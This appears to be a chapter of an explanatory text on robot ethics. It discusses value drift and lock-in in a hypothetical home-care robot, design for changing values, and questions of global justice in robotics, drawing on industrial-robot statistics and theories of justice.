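Drift can happen through small steps that all look reasonable. Suppose the home-care robot films for two hours a day because its users accept that much. After a year at any level of filming, the typical user would accept 20 per cent more. The company asks its users every January and adjusts the robot to match. After ten years the robot films for 2 × 1.2¹⁰ hours, or more than 12 hours a day, although nobody ever proposed that much and the company followed its users' wishes at every step.

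As an example of lock-in, suppose the robot follows a rule, written in 2026, to consult the daughter about medical matters once her mother is over eighty. By 2040, most people might think this is disrespectful. But thousands of robots would still be calling daughters, doctors would be used to waiting for the daughters' answers, and a child who grew up with such a robot might think this is how families work. If the company had gone bankrupt in 2031, there might be nobody who could change the rule.

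Lock-in can also come from AI models that learn from their users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as one set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and staying so while the alternatives fade. It suggests that such a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to people as if they were independent information, and then learns from the people it has influenced.

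They made a mathematical model with one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imprecise measurements. The adviser combines everybody's beliefs and announces the result, and each person then combines the announcement with her own measurements. She doesn't realise that the announcement already includes her earlier belief, so she counts the same evidence twice. If λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser, the group becomes certain of a wrong number whenever

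(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is roughly the share of the group's confidence that comes back after passing through the adviser. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.09, it is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so this echo fades and people eventually find the right number. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, so after ten round trips the echo is almost seven times as strong. New measurements keep arriving at the same pace but count for less and less, so the errors in the early ones become permanent.

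The people in this model never talk to each other or check claims against other sources, so the condition may be harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in, and that people probably trust an adviser less when it speaks for a very large group. The model also assumes that a correct answer exists. People can become just as stuck on a value, but the mathematics doesn't show which values are mistaken.

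The team also simulated 100 people consulting an authority about four controversial topics, using copies of a small language model that were instructed how far to trust the authority. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinion started in two camps and was tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. Because the participants were language models, the simulation shows more about how lock-in could happen than about whether people would behave that way.

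The only evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models rather than robots. After new versions came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In some cases it rose, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things. The range of concepts in messages can narrow without users' values narrowing, and a new version can also change who uses the model and for what.

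Drift and lock-in call for opposite precautions. A company that never updates the robot's values will avoid most of the drift that updates can cause, but it risks locking in the values of 2026. If the company updates them every January to match its users' values, it avoids lock-in, but the robot may follow opinions it has helped to create.

### Designing for values that change

In *Design for value change* (2018), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel observes that value-sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change while people use a technology. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where fake news and political polarisation made truth and preventing harm important in deciding which messages to allow. Values may also change as people use robots. Abbo and colleagues point out that some values, such as fairness and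 autonomy, take shape and develop over time as people interact with a robot, so designers can't learn everything about them from interviews beforehand.

Van de Poel proposes technical features for dealing with such change, under the headings of adaptability, flexibility and robustness. In a home-care robot, they could look like this:

- **Adaptability:** somebody can change the robot after the sale. Its rules about who may see the pictures are in a separate file, which the family can have revised without replacing the robot.
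- **Flexibility:** people can use the same robot in different ways. It can detect a fall with its camera, a floor sensor or a wristband, so a household that comes to dislike cameras can cover the lens and still get help.
- **Robustness:** the robot remains acceptable even if values change in ways nobody expected. It analyses each image on board and deletes it at once, so there is no archive for a future owner with fewer scruples to exploit.

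Each feature has a drawback. The floor sensor makes the robot more expensive, and without the images, a doctor can't see how the old woman fell.

None of them gives the company a way to detect when values have changed. *Value Change Sensitive Design* therefore calls for designers to monitor changes in values throughout a product's life, including during maintenance. For the home-care robot, this should mean asking people who don't own one as well as those who do. The company should also record the reasons for its original rules. If the camera was off at night because the woman wanted to undress unobserved, a later team can check whether that reason still holds before it counts votes.

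### Are adaptable rules less safe?

An engineer might object that rules people can change are easier to abuse. The old woman's nephew could tell the robot that the family no longer minds if he borrows her bank card. The company could claim that values have changed just when it needs bedroom videos to train a new model. Jackson and Williams warn designers that people don't always give robots instructions in good faith, and mention research in which children abused robots out of curiosity.

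Robots that can change their values are also harder to certify. An inspector can test and approve a robot with fixed rules, but if the rules can change, the approval may mean little after the next update. If 20 rules can each be on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and testing could easily miss a dangerous one.

Much of this objection applies to robots that let anybody change anything. A safer robot would have fixed rules, such as limits on the force of its arm and a ban on sending pictures to strangers, and a few settings that people can adjust. With three settings of four levels each, there are only 4³ = 64 combinations, and an inspector could test them all. Any change outside that range would need a new inspection. The robot could also refuse to learn new permissions from conversation, so the nephew could not change them by insisting. A change to who sees the pictures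 could require the woman's consent, take effect after a week and be easy to reverse.

Fixed rules don't prevent manipulation either. A company that wants more video can leave the robot's rules unchanged and influence its customers instead, by sending them cheerful daily clips that make filming seem normal. An inspector who tested only the robot would miss this, because the robot would still be following its original rules.

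The objection is stronger when applied to the fixed core, because somebody has to choose what goes into it and a mistake there would be the hardest to correct. Physical limits belong in it, since people's bones will be as breakable in 2040 as they are now. A rule about who speaks for an old woman would probably be safer as an adjustable setting with an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it every few years and either renew it or explain the change.

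## What would global justice ask of people who build robots?

Under global justice, engineers should say who a robot is for and why that person needs it, and should not exclude poorer people from its benefits without good reason. Research funders and governments would have much greater duties, because they choose which projects get money and can compensate workers who lose out because of them. People who agree that robotics is unfair disagree about why, and their reasons can lead them to favour different projects.

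### From a worry to four claims

Cerqui described people who wonder whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently, but wondering commits nobody to anything. Their concern could become four definite claims:

- **Access:** nobody should go without a robot that meets an important need only because she is poor, old or born in the wrong country.
- **Research:** part of the public money for robotics should go to the problems of people who can't pay for solutions.
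- **Gains and losses:** people whose work makes robots possible, or who lose their jobs to them, should get a fair share of what robots earn.
- **Decisions:** the people a robot affects should have a say in whether and how companies build it.

Someone can accept one claim about global justice and reject another. Veruggio and Operto listed fair access separately from technology's effects on the global distribution of wealth and power. They also worried that armies might use robots against populations without them, and giving everyone military robots would do little to solve that problem.

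According to Veruggio, people who hold the global-justice position never explicitly ask what robots are for. Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024) suggest a way to ask this in *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*. They want researchers to name the community a project should benefit and the human capabilities it should enhance, meaning what people are able to do or be. Researchers should also give evidence that the community wants this, describe the social conditions that hold it back, and work out who has power over whom.

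The makers of the home-care robot might answer that it is for old women who live alone in cities with fast internet, that it lets these women stay at home after a fall, and that many of them dread moving to a care home. Writing this down would make it hard for the makers to overlook women who don't have fast internet.

Someone who needs help may not need a robot. If a woman falls because her hallway is dark, a lamp might be enough. Williams said on the podcast AI for All Tomorrows in June 2025 that he wants designers to ask whether robots are "really the right solution in the first place". *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for universities to teach engineers about alternative solutions.

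### Where factories install robots

The most detailed figures on the robotics divide cover factories. About 5 million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The country figures below come from two news reports on the same statistics, ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) and InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). The last column divides the country figures by rounded populations.

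| Country | New industrial robots in 2025 | Per million inhabitants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 30,200 | about 580 |
| Germany | 24,800 | about 300 |
| Japan | 36,200 | about 290 |
| China | 354,000 | about 250 |
| United States | 38,400 | about 110 |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | about 40 |
| Brazil | nearly 4,300 | about 20 |
| India | nearly 10,500 | about 7 |

South Korea installed roughly 80 times as many robots per person as India. In 2024, Asia accounted for 74 per cent of new robots, Europe for 16 and the Americas for 9, according to the federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). That leaves about 1 per cent for Africa, Australia and the Pacific islands together, or slightly more if the shares were rounded down.

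China does not fit neatly into a division between a rich North and a poor South. It was still fairly poor at the time of the Sanremo symposium, but in 2025 it installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of those, so much of the profit stayed in the country. The International Federation of Robotics credits a national robotics strategy that China launched ten years earlier. Even so, China had only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,220 in South Korea.

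People in a poorer country don't necessarily own the robots installed there. Robot installations in Brazil rose by 38 per cent in 2025, mostly because its car industry tripled its purchases. InfoCom reports that the federation thinks investment by Chinese carmakers probably explains this. Brazilian workers may get wages and training from these factories, but the owners abroad will take the profits and choose the robots.

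Statistics on factory robots show which countries have the engineers, suppliers and repair shops that other robots will need too. They don't measure access to robots at home or in clinics.

### Whom researchers have in mind

Zhu and colleagues examined the 521 papers presented at the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2012 and 2022. Only 99 named a group of users, and 90 of these (17 per cent of all papers) clearly considered what that group needed. Most of these 90 were about teachers, autistic children, people with certain disabilities, medical staff, or people who wanted comfort and company. Low-income communities and communities of colour were missing from this list.

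The researchers then compared the 90 papers with ten human capabilities listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Thirty-five papers dealt with learning, imagination and thought, 21 with bodily health and only four with play. Papers that didn't name a community often aimed at trust, efficiency or better algorithms.

One of the three researchers classified all the papers using her own judgement, though she tried to be generous. A paper about a more reliable gripper may later help poor people without mentioning them. Zhu and colleagues admit that all their own work would fail at least one of their criteria. They were thinking of disadvantage in American society, so their count doesn't show how many papers considered poorer countries. Still, the count agrees with the much larger survey of robotics papers, in which poverty hardly appeared.

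A useful invention can widen a gap if people who are already better off get it first. Zhu and colleagues mention electronic smartboards, which helped pupils learn but increased inequality because they went disproportionately to well-funded schools. An expensive teaching robot might do the same. If the home-care robot let wealthy women live at home two years longer and did nothing for poor women, it would widen the gap between them by two years without harming anyone.

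### Workers in other countries

Robots can put people out of work in countries where nobody has installed any. Wages make up a smaller share of costs in an automated factory, so its owner has less reason to produce in a low-wage country. The International Federation of Robotics expects demand for robots to grow partly because companies are relocating production and building factories in countries with high wages or too few workers. A woman who assembles car wiring in northern Mexico could therefore lose her job to a robot in Ohio.

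Installation figures can't show how often this happens. In 2025, installations rose by 12 per cent in the United States and fell by 7 per cent in Mexico, but trade policy or carmakers' investment plans might explain both changes. Researchers could learn more by comparing Mexican towns that sell to heavily automated American industries with towns that sell to less automated ones. Suppose employment falls by 6 per cent in the exposed towns and by 2 per cent in the others. If the towns would otherwise have developed alike, American robots eliminated 4 per cent of the jobs in the exposed towns, or 2,000 jobs in a town that had 50,000. Researchers would also have to look for gains, because an American factory that sells more cars may order more Mexican parts.

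Imported robots can also replace local workers. Williams recalls that after a publicity event for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, social media influencers, some of them South African, imagined it taking over the housework that Black women do in South Africa. Their posts suggest who might lose work to robots, though they don't show that anyone has. If a Johannesburg family replaced its carer with a home-care robot, the family might save money and the manufacturer would make a profit, but the carer would lose her income.

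Other robots depend on workers in poorer countries whom the users never see. Williams describes a robot that taught English in South Korean classrooms. Its screen showed a white woman's face, and the children were told that it was autonomous. In fact, its operators were mostly Filipina women working from the Philippines, and software transferred their facial expressions to the face on the screen. Williams objects that the design concealed their work and identity, and reinforced the idea that a proper English teacher is white. He doesn't report what the women earned or what they thought of the job. They may have preferred it to other work available to them, but that wouldn't justify misleading the children or hiding the women.

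The remote operator of a home-care robot might work in Manila. Suppose she earns 3 dollars an hour, works 160 hours a month and looks after 30 homes. She then earns 480 dollars a month, or 16 dollars per home. Doubling her pay would add 16 dollars to each home's monthly bill, which few families who can afford the robot would find ruinous. The engineer doesn't set wages, but she can make the robot announce when a person takes over, and she can give the operator a button to end a call if a client's relative insults her.

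A robot also needs examples to learn from, and a company might pay people in a low-wage country to film themselves folding towels. They would normally be paid once, even if their recordings helped train robots that sold for years. A royalty of 1 dollar on each of 100,000 robots would give 500 workers 200 dollars each. Whether the company owes them a royalty depends on what makes a distribution fair.

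### Why would the gap be unjust?

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, compare theories of justice by what they distribute, to whom and on what basis. They point out that Zhu and colleagues want an "equitable distribution" of opportunities and resources but do not say on what basis. Suppose a charity has 100 lifting aids for 300 clinics. It could give them to the clinics with the most patients to lift, to those that would maintain them best, or to 100 clinics chosen by lot. Someone could call any of these choices equitable.

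Rawls required equal basic rights and liberties for everyone. Beyond that, he accepted inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. A country could therefore let companies sell expensive home-care robots if this helped its poorest people more than any other arrangement would, for instance through taxes on the profits. But Rawls meant this rule for a single society. He thought richer countries have a duty to help very poor ones develop decent institutions, and that this duty ends once those institutions are in place, even if the countries remain unequal.

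Cosmopolitans think that principles of justice apply to all people regardless of nationality. Some extend Rawls's rule to the whole world, because people don't choose where they are born, just as they don't choose their parents' income. A defender of Rawls can reply that fellow citizens owe each other more because they live under the same laws and pay for the same institutions. But robots cross borders, and many of the rules about them apply internationally. For example, a clinic in Malawi may be unable to copy a patented gripper because of trade rules it had no part in writing.

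In the capability approach, Amartya Sen and Nussbaum ask what people are actually able to do and be, so owning a robot is not a benefit in itself. An old woman with a broken robot and no mechanic within 200 kilometres can do no more than she could without it. On Nussbaum's version, a society should first bring everyone up to a decent minimum of each capability. A robot can then be compared with a lamp, a nurse or a better road by how much each helps people reach that minimum. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about who writes the list of capabilities and how much of each is enough, and that communities may value them differently.

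**Decolonial criticism.** In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) distinguish the end of colonial rule over a territory from structural decolonisation, which means undoing the colonial patterns that survive in economics, language, culture and ways of thinking. They find that some practices in AI development partly continue the relationship between "metropole" and "periphery", the centre of an empire and the places it ruled. They also cite research on how companies turn human relations into data they can sell. The workers who film themselves folding towels would fit this description if a foreign company kept the recordings, the robots and the profits.

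A decolonial critic could therefore object even to a generous distribution of robots. If engineers in Boston gave every clinic in Malawi a free robot, the engineers would still have decided what the clinics needed. *Feminist Perspective on Robot Learning Processes* (2022) applies similar ideas from Latin America to how robots learn. It draws on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who objected that the Global North's standards determine what counts as good science. One of its examples is a set of robot navigation tests that included no women. A robot that passed such tests might still make women uncomfortable, and a robot tested only in Swedish flats might do badly in a crowded house in Lagos.

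This criticism helps to identify who has power, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. A wealthy landowner in a former colony lives in the periphery, while a homeless man in London lives in the metropole. To decide which of them has the better claim to help, a critic would have to use another principle, such as need.

### *Degrees of Freedom*

Tom Williams, whose laboratory also ran the experiments on robots' clarification questions, wrote the fullest recent account of robots and injustice by a roboticist, *Degrees of Freedom* (2025). Williams argues that robotics tends to reinforce white patriarchal systems of power and that roboticists can work to change those systems.

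Williams uses a framework from Black feminist thought that divides power into four kinds. A robot has interpersonal power when it persuades somebody. Roboticists exercise cultural power when their designs repeat stereotypes, as when a company gives a cleaning robot a woman's voice. They exercise disciplinary power when their robots watch people or sort them by race, and structural power when they support institutions such as the police. He told the podcast that roboticists who study social power have focused almost entirely on persuasion.

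In *Degrees of Freedom Update 2*, Williams explains that an American patent of 1868, perhaps the first for a robot, inspired the first robot in literature a few months later. Both robots took the form of a Black man. Williams argues that robots have since come to look white, but that their purpose still reflects the demand for slave-like labour. He also quotes Joseph Engelberger, a founder of industrial robotics, as saying openly that robots would take the place of slaves.

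This history is a good reason to ask who wants robot servants and why. It doesn't prove that every robot that does a servant's work is oppressive, because people can put an invention with an ugly past to better use. A robot that lifts the old woman may spare her carer a back injury. But if it lets an agency give the carer twice as many clients, the carer may end up just as tired.

Williams's argument covers only part of the global-justice position. He concentrates on race and gender, gives less space to class, and says that the history he describes matters most in the United States. Japanese engineers reacted differently to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and wanted robots to be friends instead of tools. But his practical questions apply in any country: whom a company hires to design robots, where it uses them, and whether anyone there needs them.

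### A companion robot or a lifting aid?

Suppose a public research fund has 6 million euros and two proposals. One is for a companion robot that talks to well-off old people who live alone. The other is for a cheap mechanical lifting aid for rural clinics in a poorer country, so that two nurses can get a patient out of bed safely. The fund's advisers estimate the benefits on a scale of wellbeing from 0 to 10:

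| | Companion robot | Lifting aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who benefit | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Their wellbeing now | 7 | 3 |
| Gain per person | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total gain | 10,000 | 8,000 |

A utilitarian, who wants the most wellbeing in total, would choose the companion robot on these figures. Someone who thinks gains matter more for people who are worse off would multiply the clinic patients' gain by a number *p*. They would choose the lifting aid if 8,000 × *p* is more than 10,000, which means *p* has to be above 1.25. If half the aids break and nobody can repair them, the patients' gain falls to 4,000, and *p* has to be above 2.5.

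A cosmopolitan who applied Rawls's rule strictly would choose the lifting aid in both cases, because the clinic patients are worse off and would gain something. Rawls's original rule would probably support neither project, because the buyers are not the worst-off people in their country and the patients live in another society. Under that rule, the fund might do better to adapt the companion robot for poor old people in its own country. However, the duty to assist very poor countries could justify paying for the lifting aid if it strengthened their health service.

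A supporter of the capability approach would distrust the single score and ask what people could do that they couldn't do before. A patient who has spent weeks in bed could sit outside and eat with others, and the nurses could work without hurting their backs. The companion robot is harder to judge. Nussbaum's list includes living and engaging with other people, and a chat with the robot enhances that capability if it encourages the old woman to ring her sister, but may weaken it if it replaces the call.

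A decolonial critic would ask who drew up the two proposals. The clinics might prefer a third nurse, a reliable generator or training for a local workshop. The fund could give the 6 million euros to a hospital association in that country and let it choose the problem, hire the engineers and keep the rights to the design.

The figures in the table can also mislead everyone, because they don't show what would happen without the grant. Well-off customers attract investors. If private money would bring the companion robot to 80 per cent of those 20,000 people anyway, the grant would add a gain of only 2,000, and the utilitarian would choose the lifting aid too. The fund would also need to know how many aids still work after three years, what repairs cost, whether nurses have time to use them, and what the clinics would buy with the same money.

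### How much can anyone reasonably demand?

An engineer might object that she doesn't control markets. Her employer sets the price of the home-care robot, parliament decides on subsidies, and her design choices can't lift a pensioner out of poverty. This is a strong objection to holding her personally responsible for unequal access, but funders and states can't make it, because they control budgets, patent rules and taxes.

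The engineer still makes some of the relevant choices. She may be able to use standard screws instead of special ones, let the robot work without a smartphone or a constant internet connection, and publish a repair manual. If these changes cost little, she has a duty at least to suggest them. Even if she has no influence over prices, she can also refuse certain work, such as building robots for a police force that she thinks abuses people.

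Another objection is that nobody needs to do anything, because new technology gets cheaper and spreads. If that happened quickly enough, it would weaken the case that engineers, funders and states have duties here. Suppose the home-care robot costs 20,000 euros and an ordinary pensioner can afford 1,000. If the price falls by 30 per cent a year, she can buy one in about eight and a half years. If it falls by 15 per cent a year, she has to wait more than 18 years, which is little use to her if she is already eighty.

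Factory robots do spread, but slowly compared with a lifetime. India's installations grew by an average of 27 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, and with no change in population, India would reach South Korea's present level per person in about 18 years, or in about 31 years at its 2025 rate of 15 per cent. Lower prices also don't make a robot designed for flat, well-wired city apartments work well in a house with a dirt floor, and they don't help a worker who has already lost her job.

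Outsiders may also be wrong about what poorer people need, and may not listen when corrected. This objection applies to funders and states even more than to engineers, because a foreign ministry can impose its ideas on a thousand clinics. Araiza-Illan and colleagues, a group of researchers who met in Germany in 2023, admit that they mostly represent the Global North and call for a wider range of viewpoints. They also want robots with broad effects to behave in ways that all affected people have sufficient reason to accept. A company that consults only its customers can't find out whether carers in South Africa or operators in the Philippines have sufficient reason to accept how its robots behave.

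Consulting a community can also burden it. Zhu and colleagues warn that researchers with an early, unfinished technology might waste a community's time or give it something harmful. They suggest relying on existing accounts of a community's needs for theoretical research, and developing technology that people can adapt for themselves. A lifting aid built from bicycle parts, with published drawings, would let a village mechanic correct the designers' mistakes without asking them. The risk of paternalism is therefore a reason to hand over decisions and designs, but it doesn't justify spending all the money on wealthy households.

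The last objection is that the demand has no clear limit. However much an engineer does, some people will still lack robots, and others will lack clean water, which is probably a more important need. If justice required her to work on the most urgent problem in the world, she would have to leave robotics, and so would nearly everybody else. This counts heavily against an unlimited duty for individuals. She can reasonably take a job she enjoys, build robots for customers who can pay, and spend her evenings with her children.

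States can limit how much each engineer has to do by dividing the work. A government with a robotics budget of 200 million euros could reserve 10 per cent for problems chosen by people in poorer countries. That 20 million would pay for three projects the size of the lifting aid and leave 2 million for repairs. The 10 per cent is somewhat arbitrary, as tax rates are, and voters could debate it every year. An engineer who paid her taxes and voted for the programme would have done part of her share without redesigning anything.
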